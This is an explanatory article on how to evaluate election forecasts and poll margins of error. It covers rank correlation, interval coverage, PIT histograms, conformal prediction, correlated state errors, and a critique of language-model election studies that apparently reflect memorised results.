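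Forecast C shows why the choice of formula matters. It predicts the largest swing in state 3, which did not move, and no swing in state 4, which moved most. The correlation between its predicted and actual swings is -0.82, but squaring removes the minus sign, so C scores about 0.67. The version based on errors is safer. Neither version penalizes a uniform bias, as A's perfect scores show, so neither can replace a measure of bias.

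R² is a demanding test in current American elections because state swings differ so little from the national swing. If state margins have a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.994 between elections leaves only about 2 points of state-specific movement. To beat the baseline, a forecast has to predict each state's departure from the national swing with an error smaller than that.

### A language model that already knew the result

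Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, describes a study in which a language model reproduced the 2020 state results with a correlation above 0.9. In that study, *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning* (Yu, Weng and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o was given descriptions of synthetic voters built from census data, inferred each voter's ideology, and then predicted their vote. The paper's April 2025 version reports a different statistic, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90, which measures how well the model separated Republican wins from Democratic ones. That figure matches the average of the model's success rates in the two groups, since it correctly called 7 of 8 Republican states and 12 of 13 Democratic ones.

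A correlation above 0.9 would be unremarkable here even if the model had used no information about 2020. Ten of the 21 states were safe, which makes the range of results wide. According to *All together now?*, the 2016 results correlate with the 2020 results at 0.993, so using them as the forecast would probably have given a higher correlation.

The model's training data ran into 2023, so it covered the 2020 election. Yu and colleagues also tested the model on real survey respondents. Without information on their ideology, it gave Trump 63% of the two-party vote in 2016, which he won, and 30% in 2020, which he lost. The true figures in those samples were 48% and 41%. Knowledge of the results seems to have pulled the model's estimates towards the winner. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) asked a model for the 2020 state results directly, and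 for most states it put over 90% of the probability within a point of the actual result. The paper treats this as evidence that the model reflects voting behaviour, but memorisation is a simpler explanation.

In a follow-up, *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the 2020 match may reflect recall of the results, and they test the method on 2024. Their predictions for six of the seven swing states have a ρ of -0.43 with the results. In Nevada, Trump won 51.6% of the two-party vote, but the prediction was 34.8%. Adding their predictions for Florida, Texas, Minnesota and New Hampshire raises ρ to 0.38, largely because those four states are further from the middle. Neither value is statistically significant, but neither suggests that the method is as accurate as it seemed to be for 2020.

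Morris found a similar gap in a test with 1,500 synthetic respondents. On approval of Trump, the best model's estimates for demographic groups had a correlation of 0.93 with the real survey but were off by 8 points on average. On a newer question about zoning rules, the model's estimates had the less popular answer ahead.

### When the order matters

Order matters most for finding the tipping-point state, which gives the winner an electoral college majority. The election-data site Akashic finds it by listing the winner's states from safest to closest and adding up their electoral votes until the total reaches 270. In 2024 that state was Pennsylvania. Trump would still have had 287 votes without Wisconsin and Michigan, his two closest wins, but losing Pennsylvania's 19 as well would have left him with 268. Ranking the states in their 2020 order would have given Wisconsin instead.

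A uniform bias does not change which state is the tipping point, so a forecast that is 3 points too Democratic everywhere can still identify it. Swapping Idaho and Wyoming in the ranking makes no difference either. The tipping point depends on the order of the states near the middle, and errors there barely change a correlation over fifty states.

Campaigns also care about the order of states when they decide where to spend money. An error in the order can lead them to spend in the wrong state, but a uniform bias doesn't change the order. They need to know how far each state is from the tipping point too, because a state half a point away deserves much more attention than one 6 points away, even if the two are adjacent in the ranking.

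Rank correlation can also compare movements over time. It ignores a constant bias, which makes sense here because a poll that is always 2 points too Democratic can still show when opinion shifted. Cerina used it to compare the ups and downs of the 2024 polls with those of the polling average, but expected little from the test because there were only five polls. With five observations, only a perfect match in order is significant at the 5% level.

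## How does 90% interval coverage reveal miscalibration?

Bias, RMSE and rank correlation use only the point estimates. Two forecasters with the same estimates therefore get the same scores, even if one states a range of 2 points and the other a range of 20. Coverage tests the range. For 90% intervals, it is the share of districts whose result fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predictive distribution:

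Coverage = (1/n) × Σ [L ≤ result ≤ U]

L and U are the lower and upper ends of a district's interval. The bracket equals 1 if the result lies between them and 0 otherwise. A well-calibrated forecaster should score about 90% over many districts.

In the invented election, every 90% interval extends 5 points either side of the estimate. Forecast A misses each state by 3 points and Forecast C misses by at most 4, so their intervals cover all six results. Forecast B's intervals cover only four. Its interval for state 1 runs from -19 to -9, but the result was -20, and its interval for state 6 runs from 11.8 to 21.8, but the result was 24. Coverage can't be exactly 90% with six states; the nearest possible values are 83% and 100%. Over the 54 electoral college districts, about five results should fall outside a well-calibrated forecast's intervals.

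### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

Coverage far below 90% can mean that the intervals are too narrow or that they are centred in the wrong place. Cerina, for example, reports 61% coverage for the 2024 poll's margins.

A correct 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. An interval that contains only 61% of results extends 0.86 standard deviations. Dividing 1.645 by 0.86 gives 1.9, so the intervals are about half as wide as they should be.

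Alternatively, the widths could be right and every estimate off by the same amount. If that shift is s standard deviations, then:

Coverage = Φ(1.645 − s) − Φ(−1.645 − s)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Setting s to 1.36 gives 61% again.

The table works out both cases for intervals of 5 points either side, which imply a standard deviation of about 3.

| | Intervals too narrow | Every estimate too low |
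|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | -4.1 |
| RMSE | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Results below the interval | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Results inside | 61% | 61% |
| Results above the interval | 19.5% | 39% |

Both the bias and the direction of the misses show whether the intervals are too narrow or the estimates are all too low. With 61% coverage over 54 districts, 21 results fall outside their intervals. If the intervals are too narrow, about half of these results should lie above their intervals and half below, whereas if the estimates are all too low, nearly all should lie above.

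Shifted estimates and narrow intervals need different corrections. Adding 4.1 points to every estimate would restore 90% coverage if the estimates are shifted, but would lower it to about 50% if the intervals are too narrow. Widening the intervals raises coverage in both cases. If the estimates are shifted, though, the forecaster has to make the intervals 1.6 times as wide, the point estimates stay wrong, and the remaining misses are still all on one side.

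Attenuation can lower coverage just as narrow intervals do. Forecast B has almost no bias and one miss on each side, which suggests that its intervals are too narrow. Intervals of 7.2 points either side would have covered all six states, but they would be far too wide in the two close states, where B's errors were only 0.3 and 0.6 points. The result fell below the interval in the most Democratic state and above it in the most Republican one, which points to attenuation. Listing the misses in order of forecast margin reveals this pattern, which a count of misses on each side would hide.

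### Why a high score can be a bad sign

Coverage above 90% is also a calibration failure, but it is a poor measure of how much too wide the intervals are. Intervals half as wide as they should be reduce coverage from 90% to 59%, while intervals twice as wide as they should be raise it only to 99.9%, and making them ten times too wide hardly changes it further. A reader who sees 100% coverage therefore can't tell whether the intervals were slightly too wide or so wide that they were almost uninformative.

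Intervals that are too wide also distort the win probabilities. If a forecast has the Democrat ahead by 4 points, widening its 90% interval from ±5 to ±10 points raises the Republican's chance of winning from 9% to 26%.

Coverage also doesn't depend on how far a result falls outside the interval. The result in State 6 was 2.2 points outside Forecast B's interval, and it would have counted the same at 40 points outside. Where a result falls within the interval doesn't matter either, so coverage doesn't penalize A for having all six results on the same side of its estimates, or C for picking the wrong winner in both close states.

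Coverage does not measure sharpness, so a forecaster can reach the target without knowing anything about the election. They could state an interval from -100 to +100 in 49 of the 54 districts and a single impossible value in the other five, for coverage of 49/54, or 91%. Statisticians have described versions of this trick as a warning. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "trivial predictor" that switches between infinite and empty intervals on a fixed schedule, so its coverage is exactly right at the end of every cycle. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes a random version, which gives the whole number line with 90% probability and an empty interval otherwise.

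Reporting the average interval width alongside coverage exposes these crude ways of gaming coverage, but it can miss subtler ones. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who predict recovery times. In their population, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three-quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest, chosen at random, that they will recover immediately. Both are right for 60% of patients, but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years, which is shorter than Alice's 4.

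Whether a forecaster can shorten the average 90% interval, while keeping its coverage, by giving some districts zero-width intervals and widening the others depends on the shape of the errors. Min and colleagues shortened the average by about 1% in a simulation whose errors clustered around two separate values. With bell-shaped errors, a forecaster who gave 4% of districts zero-width intervals would have to widen the others enough to make the average about 9% longer. It is therefore reasonable to report average width alongside coverage for most election forecasts, although the interval score, a proper scoring rule, is a safer way to combine the two.

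More realistically, overall coverage can mislead without any deliberate cheating. A forecaster might cover all 47 safe districts with generous intervals but only two of the seven swing states. Overall coverage would still be 91%, but only 29% in the places readers care about. Cerina's poll had the opposite pattern, with intervals that covered six of the seven swing states. As with RMSE, coverage is worth publishing separately for both groups.

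### Several levels instead of one

When a forecaster publishes draws, a grader can compute and check an interval at any level, not just 90%. For the three invented forecasts, the 50% interval extends 2.05 points either side of the estimate, and the 80% interval extends 3.9 points.

| Forecast | 50% interval | 80% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
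| C | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

All six results were 3 points from Forecast A's estimates. Its 90% intervals were wide enough to contain them all despite this bias. Its 50% intervals should have contained half of the results, but they extended only 2.05 points either side of each estimate and contained none.

Checking coverage at more levels is less helpful for telling whether intervals are too narrow or shifted to one side. In the two cases that each gave 61% coverage at the 90% level, the narrow intervals would cover 28% of results at the 50% level and 50% at the 80% level, while the shifted ones would cover 23% and 46%. These differences are too small to detect reliably with fifty-odd districts, so the direction of the misses remains the better guide.

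The probability integral transform (PIT) shows the direction of each miss and tests all interval levels together. For each district, it is the share of the forecast's draws that fall below the actual result. If 420 of 500 draws are below the result, the PIT value is 0.84. A result at the forecast median has a value of 0.5, and one outside the 90% interval has a value below 0.05 or above 0.95. If the forecasts are calibrated, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of that range.

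| State | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

With more districts, a grader would plot these values as a histogram. Intervals that are too narrow produce a U shape, with too many results at both ends. In the 61% example, a quarter of districts would fall in the lowest tenth and another quarter in the highest. Intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. Estimates that are all too low pile the values up on the right, and in the 61% example 53% of districts would fall in the highest tenth.

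The histogram alone doesn't reveal Forecast B's attenuation, because its six PIT values are spread almost evenly, roughly as a calibrated forecast's would be. Plotting the values against the forecast margins reveals it, because they rise steadily from the most Democratic state to the most Republican. A calibrated forecast's PIT values should be unrelated to its margins.

For 2024, Cerina calculates something close to a PIT value, the share of draws at least as extreme as the result, counted on the result's side of the median. This equals the PIT value or 1 minus it, whichever is smaller, so a figure below 0.05 means the result was outside the 90% interval. The figure doesn't show the direction of the error, so Forecast A would get 0.16 in every state whether it was 3 points too low or too high.

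Cerina uses these figures to test the forecast as a null hypothesis, which would be rejected if the result were surprising enough. Vague forecasts are harder to reject, so passing the test means little unless the distributions are also fairly narrow.

### How often polls miss their stated margins

Pollsters usually publish 95% margins of error rather than 90% intervals, but the scoring works the same way. In large collections of past polls, the margins cover far fewer than 95% of results.

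In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues examined 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. They compared the Republican share of the two-party vote in each poll with the result, and calculated each poll's 95% margin of error from its sample size, using the textbook formula.

| Office | Polls | Races | RMSE | RMSE from sampling alone | Polls inside the 95% margin |
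|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 1,646 | 241 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Governor | 1,079 | 188 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% |
| President | 1,496 | 179 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of polls. Stanford Engineering's *The margin of error is bigger than you think*, a summary of the study, mistakenly gives them as shares of races. The average race had seven polls, and some could fall within their margins of error while others fell outside. Counting by poll also gives more weight to races with more polls.

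The bell-curve calculation reproduces these figures quite well. Senate margins of error extend 3.9 points (1.96 × 2.0), while the errors have a typical size of 3.7 points. This predicts coverage of 71% for Senate races, and the same calculation gives 71% for governors and 88% for presidents. Errors across the whole collection were centred close to zero, so neither party benefited overall.

The polls of any one race can still be biased. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated that the error shared by polls of the same race had an average size of 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races. These biases went in different directions in different races, so they cancelled out across races. Polls pooled from many races can therefore miss on both sides, as if their margins of error were merely too narrow, even though the polls of many individual races are biased.

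The best-known figure is lower: in the last week before the vote, about 60% of polls' 95% intervals contained the result. It comes from Kotak and Moore's *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate* (Behavioral Science & Policy, 2022), which used 1,931 polls of presidential general elections and the Iowa and New Hampshire primaries from 2008 to 2020. These polls gave 6,654 estimates of a candidate's vote share. A year before the vote, only about 40% of the intervals contained the result. Counts had reported the same 60% for an earlier version of the study, which used 1,400 polls and stopped at 2016.

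Errors for candidates in the same poll are not independent, because overestimating one candidate's share means underestimating someone else's. Kotak and Moore repeated the analysis with one score per poll and reached the same conclusion. They also found no significant difference between primaries and general elections.

Undecided voters probably explain part of the gap between 60% and the 88% for presidential polls in the other study. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues removed undecided voters before comparing polls with results, while Kotak and Moore scored each candidate's share separately. Suppose a poll has the candidates at 47% and 44%, with 9% undecided, and the result is 51% to 48%. The poll's 3-point lead matches the result, but with a 3-point margin of error, both candidates' shares count as misses.

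Morris avoids this problem by scoring the lead. About 23% of the 10,443 polls in that collection missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the expected 5%. Coverage was therefore 77%, close to the 79% that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' three figures average across all polls.

Morris's numbers also suggest that very large misses are more common than a bell curve allows. If the errors were bell-shaped, coverage of 77% would mean that the margins had to be 1.6 times as wide, and one poll in twenty would miss by more than about 11 points. In Morris's data, that figure is 13 points. Checking more than one level is therefore useful, because a forecaster who widens intervals until the 80% level is right may still be overconfident at 95%.

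### What the margin of error leaves out

The standard 95% margin of error for a vote share near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents, or 3.5 points for 800 people. The formula covers only random sampling error, and it assumes that the pollster picks people at random from the electorate and that all of them answer.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues list the missing sources of error. The list of people a pollster samples from may not match the people who vote, and those who answer may differ from those who refuse. The wording or order of the questions may influence the answers, and respondents may understand a question differently from the pollster. Opinion can also change before election day, but this is probably a minor cause of error in their data, because errors were about as large a week before the vote as a month before.

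Most published margins of error understate even sampling error. Pollsters weight respondents to match the population, which makes the estimates noisier. For some leading polls, the standard error should be about 30% larger because of this, but many pollsters still use the simple formula, which ignores the effect of weighting.

Extra noise of this kind cannot explain the whole problem. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual sampling variance and averaged them within each race. The real poll averages still missed the election results by more than the simulated averages did, especially in races for senator and governor. Polls of the same race must have shared some of their error, likely because they used similar sampling lists, similar rules for guessing who will vote, and similar corrections for people who don't respond.

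Shared errors may have become more important since then. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, a researcher describes newer work on 6,375 polls from 318 Senate elections between 1990 and 2022. The work found a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors, which would make individual polls more accurate but reduce the benefit of averaging them.

### Doubling the margin

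The simplest correction is to double every published margin. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' overall RMSE of 3.5 points is about twice what the usual margins imply. Kotak and Moore found that margins needed to be twice as wide for polls taken in the last week before an election, and 3.5 times as wide for polls taken 70 weeks before.

Doubling is easy to explain and needs no new data, but it assumes that the missing error grows and shrinks with sampling error. A bias in who answers the phone stays the same size however many people the pollster calls. The table assumes every poll has a bias of 2 points on vote share, about the average for the Senate and governor races.

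| Respondents | Published margin | Coverage | Doubled margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 3.5 | 80% | 6.9 | 99.7% |
| 3,200 | 1.7 | 38% | 3.5 | 95% |
| 12,800 | 0.9 | 0.5% | 1.7 | 27% |

Larger polls are more accurate here, but their coverage is worse. Going from 800 respondents to 3,200 reduces the RMSE from 2.7 to 2.2 points, but coverage falls by more than half because the stated margin shrinks much faster than the actual error. Doubling the stated margin makes the interval far too wide for the small poll and leaves it far too narrow for the largest.

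A commenter on *Survey Statistics* made this objection, adding that small, carefully designed surveys often have less total error than huge online ones. Gelman, who co-wrote the 2018 study, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary of its results but a problematic general rule. The factor would also have been too large for the study's presidential polls, whose RMSE was only 1.25 times the sampling figure.

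Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' own recommendation is more careful. They suggest that pollsters add the historical bias and extra variance to the reported margin:

Margin = 1.96 × √(sampling variance + typical squared bias)

With a typical bias of 2 points, the margin is 5.2 points for 800 respondents, 4.3 for 3,200 and 4.0 for 12,800, and it approaches 3.9 as the sample grows. If biases vary from race to race along a bell curve, this margin gives the right coverage at every sample size, but only if past biases are a good guide to the next one. The formula also doesn't shift the estimate, so in a year with an unusually large bias most of the misses will still be on one side.

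Printing a warning next to the usual margin of error is easier, but it doesn't seem to correct readers' overconfidence. Kotak and Moore showed 217 people a poll result in several formats, some of which stated how often past polls had captured the outcome. Participants' average confidence was 60%, while average historical accuracy was 50%, and the warnings did not make confidence match accuracy.

### A total margin of error

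Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculate the missing error from assumptions about a poll instead of from past polls. Their total margin of error is the square root of the largest mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) possible under those assumptions.

They concentrate on people who do not respond. If r is the response rate and the analyst believes that nonrespondents' support for a candidate lies somewhere in a range of width w, the best estimate assumes the middle of that range. Then:

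Largest possible bias = ½ × (1 − r) × w

One example is a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between the two candidates, 54.4% supported Trump over Biden.

| Assumption about nonrespondents | Estimate for Trump | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| They vote like respondents | 54.4% | ±2.5 |
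| Nothing is known about them | 50.1% | ±49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% support Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 |
| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% | ±5.1 |

The first margin is the usual one, the standard error multiplied by 1.96. The other three do not include that factor, and without it the first would be only 1.3.

Sampling error contributes almost nothing to the last three rows. Because only 1.4% of people responded, the margin depends almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about the other 98.6%. Weighting does not help in the second row, because nonrespondents could differ from respondents within every age group and education level.

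This makes the assumption visible, an advantage over a margin that implicitly sets the difference to zero. But the method doesn't determine which assumption to use, and the same poll can yield margins from 5 to 49 points depending on that choice. The historical record suggests that the wider ranges are too pessimistic for polls near an election. An analyst would have to assume a range only about 7 points wide to get a total margin equal to Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' RMSE of 3.5.

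Dominitz and Manski are wary of using the record this way because doing so treats past polls as random draws from a larger population of polls. Their margin is a worst case with no stated probability, so a grader can count how often results fall inside it but has no 90% or 95% target to compare the count with.

### Intervals fitted to past misses

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the sizes of earlier forecast errors, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits a model on one set of results and uses it to predict a second, called the calibration set. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the resulting interval as centred on the new prediction, with a width taken from the sizes of the errors in the calibration set.

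To build a 90% interval from n past misses, the forecaster sorts the misses from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 50 past misses, this is the 46th smallest. If it is 6.5 points, every new interval extends 6.5 points either side of the estimate. A finite interval requires at least nine past misses. With only six, the formula gives position seven, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite.

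The method guarantees coverage of at least 90% on average if the old and new misses are exchangeable, meaning that the new miss is equally likely to take any place when all the misses are ranked by size. A badly biased model can still get valid intervals because its past misses will also have been large, but its estimates remain biased.

Elections may not satisfy this assumption. On election night in 2020, the Washington Post used a conformal method to predict the vote in counties that had not reported from the results in those that had. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that counties do not report in random order, because polls close earlier in the east. It repeats the prediction with counties sorted by time zone and tests a method that adjusts its intervals as results arrive. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses similar county data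 to test conformal methods that give some past errors more weight than others.

The guarantee also holds only on average. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* notes that there is just one Santa Clara County, so without further assumptions, the results in other counties can't be used to infer its vote. Similarly, a forecast's intervals can have 90% coverage across all states while being too wide in safe states and too narrow in close ones. A forecaster can calibrate on similar states only, but then has fewer forecast errors to calibrate with.

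Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data*, applied the idea to state margins. Their model corrects each state's polls for the errors of 2016 and 2020, and it predicted the right winner in all 44 states that had 2024 polls. To estimate how sure one could have been of each call, they first used the bootstrap, a standard technique that simulates new data many times and measures how much the predictions vary. The estimated chance of a wrong call was below 0.01% in most swing states, including Pennsylvania and Michigan.

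The model's calls were correct, but interval coverage shows that its bootstrap standard errors were far too small. Zheng and colleagues list these standard errors for eleven states, most of them competitive, and in the closest states they are roughly half a point on the margin. In Wisconsin, the model predicted that Trump would win the two-party vote by about 6 points, and he won by about 1. Ninety-percent intervals built from these standard errors would have missed the result in all eleven states. The bootstrap allowed for sampling noise and for uncertainty in estimating past polling errors, but not for the possibility that polling errors in 2024 would differ from those in earlier years.

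The conformal method gives a 49.4% chance of a wrong call in each of six of the seven main swing states, and 33.5% in Wisconsin. These figures are far more believable than 0.01%, but a reader learns little from the same 49.4% in six states except that the races were close.

The calibration is also weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues fitted the model on 2020 and calibrated it on 2016, partly because the polls in both 2016 and 2024 turned out to have overstated the chance of a Democratic win. No one could have known this about the 2024 polls before the vote. To get more calibration data, they treated each 2016 poll as a separate observation of its state's result and measured the gap between that poll and the model's prediction. Because this method compares the model with polls instead of the vote, it could miss an error shared by all of a state's polls. Calibrating on certified results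 would fix this, but it would provide at most one error per state for each past election, and those errors tend to be correlated.

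## How much can one election prove about calibration?

A presidential election produces 51 results, one for each state and the District of Columbia. If the errors in different states were independent, that would be enough for a strict test of coverage. The number of results inside well-calibrated 90% intervals would have a mean of 51 × 0.9 = 45.9 and a standard deviation of √(51 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 2.1, so a calibrated forecaster would nearly always cover between 42 and 50 states. Coverage of 61%, the figure for Cerina's 2024 poll, would mean about 31 states, which is nearly seven standard deviations below the mean and too few for bad luck to explain.

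The calculation fails because the errors are not independent. Pollsters in different states use similar methods and have trouble reaching the same kinds of voters, so when they underestimate a candidate's support in one state, they usually do so in others. Gelman and colleagues warn that testing a model on the roughly 500 state results from ten past elections does not provide 500 independent data points.

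### One calibrated forecast, very different scores

Suppose each state's error on the margin has two parts. The national error is the same in every state and has a standard deviation of 3 points. The local error is independent from state to state and has a standard deviation of 2 points. The national figure is realistic, since the average errors of state polls in the four presidential elections from 2012 to 2024 have a root mean square of 3.05 points.

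The total error in a state then has a standard deviation of √(9 + 4) = 3.6 points, and an honest 90% interval extends 5.9 points either side of the estimate. A forecaster who publishes exactly these intervals is perfectly calibrated. Their coverage in any one election still depends almost entirely on that year's national error, g:

Expected coverage = Φ((5.9 − g)/2) − Φ((−5.9 − g)/2)

| National error, either direction | Chance of an error at least this large | Expected coverage |
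|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 97% |
| 3 | 32% | 93% |
| 4 | 18% | 83% |
| 5 | 10% | 68% |
| 6 | 5% | 49% |

The same forecast can seem too cautious or badly overconfident, depending on the national error. Its intervals cover practically every state when there is no national error, but about two-thirds of states when the error is 5 points. Coverage averages 90% over many elections, but it is about 97% in the median election and 61% or less in roughly one election in thirteen.

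### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as the correlated ones. If every pair of n observations has correlation ρ:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example, the errors in any two states have a correlation of 9/13, or 0.69, so the 51 states provide about as much information about the forecaster's bias as 1.4 independent states would. For coverage, they are equivalent to about three independent states. Coverage records only whether each result fell inside its interval, and these hits and misses have a lower correlation, about 0.32. The standard deviation of coverage is 17 percentage points, compared with 4 if the states were independent, so coverage of 61% is only 1.7 standard deviations below the target.

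Scoring counties as well as states would hardly help. For a given correlation, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, or about three for coverage here, however many places the grader adds. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, express the same limit as a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over N places and T elections:

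Variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

σ² is the variance of a single observation. Adding places shrinks only the first term, while adding elections shrinks both. In the national-plus-local example, it would take about 17 elections, or 68 years, to measure coverage as precisely as the naive test assumes one election can.

A large number of predictions can make it hard to see how few events they cover. In 2019, FiveThirtyEight (later 538) published a calibration chart based on hundreds of thousands of predictions. But Gelman and colleagues point out that the chart counted forecasts for every state on every available date, and that the contests took place in only a few election years.

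### The correlation is itself a guess

To set realistic intervals, a forecaster has to decide how large the shared error might be before knowing what it is. Current polls cannot determine this, because polls that are all 3 points too Democratic look exactly like accurate polls of an electorate that is 3 points more Democratic.

*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2025) describes how The Economist's model correlates polling errors across states. The model draws the states' errors jointly from a distribution centred on zero. The forecasters set the correlations by combining two matrices. One, with a weight of three-quarters, reflects how similar the states are in their voters and past results. The other gives every pair of states the same correlation. The weight is a rule of thumb, and Han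 and colleagues acknowledge that no one has systematically validated this way of setting the correlations.

They also tested what happens if the polls are biased on average. Using the 2016 data available two weeks before the vote, they set the expected poll bias to about 1 point of vote share in the Democrat's favour, or 2 points on the margin. The forecasts for Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin shifted towards Trump, which moved enough electoral votes to show that a headline figure such as an 80% chance of victory depends heavily on assuming zero average error. The shift was also uneven across states, because the model combines polls with economic and political predictors. A uniform error in the polls can therefore produce forecast errors that a grader would mistake for local ones.

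Wrong correlations can even raise state coverage. Gelman and colleagues explain that a forecaster who sets them too low must widen the state intervals to keep national uncertainty reasonable. In the national-plus-local example, a forecaster who assumed a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.69 would need state intervals of nearly 9 points either side, not 5.9. The wider intervals would cover nearly 99% of results on average. One election could hardly reveal the mistake, since the calibrated forecaster's intervals also cover about 97% of states in a typical year.

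Implausible predictions can show that a model is flawed before anyone votes. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Biden's share of the two-party vote in Florida, a swing state, ran from 42% to 60%. Its model also gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the electoral college if he won California, although a Republican who carried California would almost certainly win a national landslide. Gelman and colleagues, who worked on the rival Economist model, took both as signs that the correlations between states were too low.

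### Decades, or sooner?

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood ask how long it would take to show that a good presidential forecaster is better than a pundit who flips a coin. They assume that the forecaster has the same chance of being right every time, that the pundit guesses independently, and that successive elections are independent. All three assumptions make the test easier.

A forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four cycles, has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of a pundit who is right half the time after one election, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs 24 years, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years.

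It is hard to tell which of two forecasters states better probabilities when their probabilities are close. Suppose the favourite's true chance of winning is always 89%. A forecaster who always states 89% needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than one who always states 50%, but 2,588 years to have the same chance against one who always states 85%.

Using state results considerably reduces the number of elections needed to tell forecasters apart. Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate a long series of elections, including correlations between states. They then counted how many elections it took to reliably distinguish a forecaster using the true model from four competitors. The last column uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of a win and the outcome, coded as 1 for a win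 and 0 for a loss.

| Competitor | Error in electoral votes | States called correctly | State Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 653 | 55 | 17 |
| The Economist | over 1,000 | 317 | 21 |
| PredictIt (a betting market) | 44 | 23 | 22 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 39 | 27 | 14 |

Using state results greatly reduces the number of elections needed in Grimmer and colleagues' figures, from 653 to 17 for The Cycle, although they say state results provide little additional leverage. But 14 to 22 elections would still take 56 to 88 years, and the simulation assumes that neither the electorate nor the forecasts change. Grimmer and colleagues also caution that the best forecaster of states may not be the best forecaster of the winner, because a few large swing states matter far more than the rest.

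Rankings based on a few elections can easily reverse. Some forecasters predict the national vote months before the election from "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the president's popularity. Poll-based forecasts were closer to the result in 2008 and 2012, but the average fundamentals forecast was closer in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, the average error was 0.9 points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for fundamentals.

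Berry (2024) replies in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that various statistical methods allow timely evaluation, and that key forecasts which have survived many election cycles are probably informative. But a forecast can be informative without being calibrated. One that copies the previous election's results is informative about most states, whatever range of uncertainty its author gives.

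In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman (2024) argues that the comparison with a coin flip ignores vote margins. A forecast in 1984 could predict that Ronald Reagan would win with about 60% of the two-party vote. It takes few elections to show that such a forecast is better than a coin flip. Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who started in 1980 and was right 85% of the time could be distinguished from a coin-flipper only in 2028. Their calculation still counts only wins and losses, which is what Gelman objects to.

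Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, suggested in the same exchange that a fairer comparison would be with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, plus some noise. He thought that scoring vote shares would distinguish forecasters from random guessers much sooner, perhaps almost immediately. The economist Rajiv Sethi suspected that a coin-flipper who bet on their own forecasts would lose a great deal of money.

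Gelman is right about the coin flip, but margins help much less with calibration. In the national-plus-local example, a forecaster might state a national standard deviation of 1.5 points, half the true figure. After one election, a standard test at the 5% level, using the exact national error, would detect this overconfidence only about a third of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time would take about 12 elections, or 48 years.

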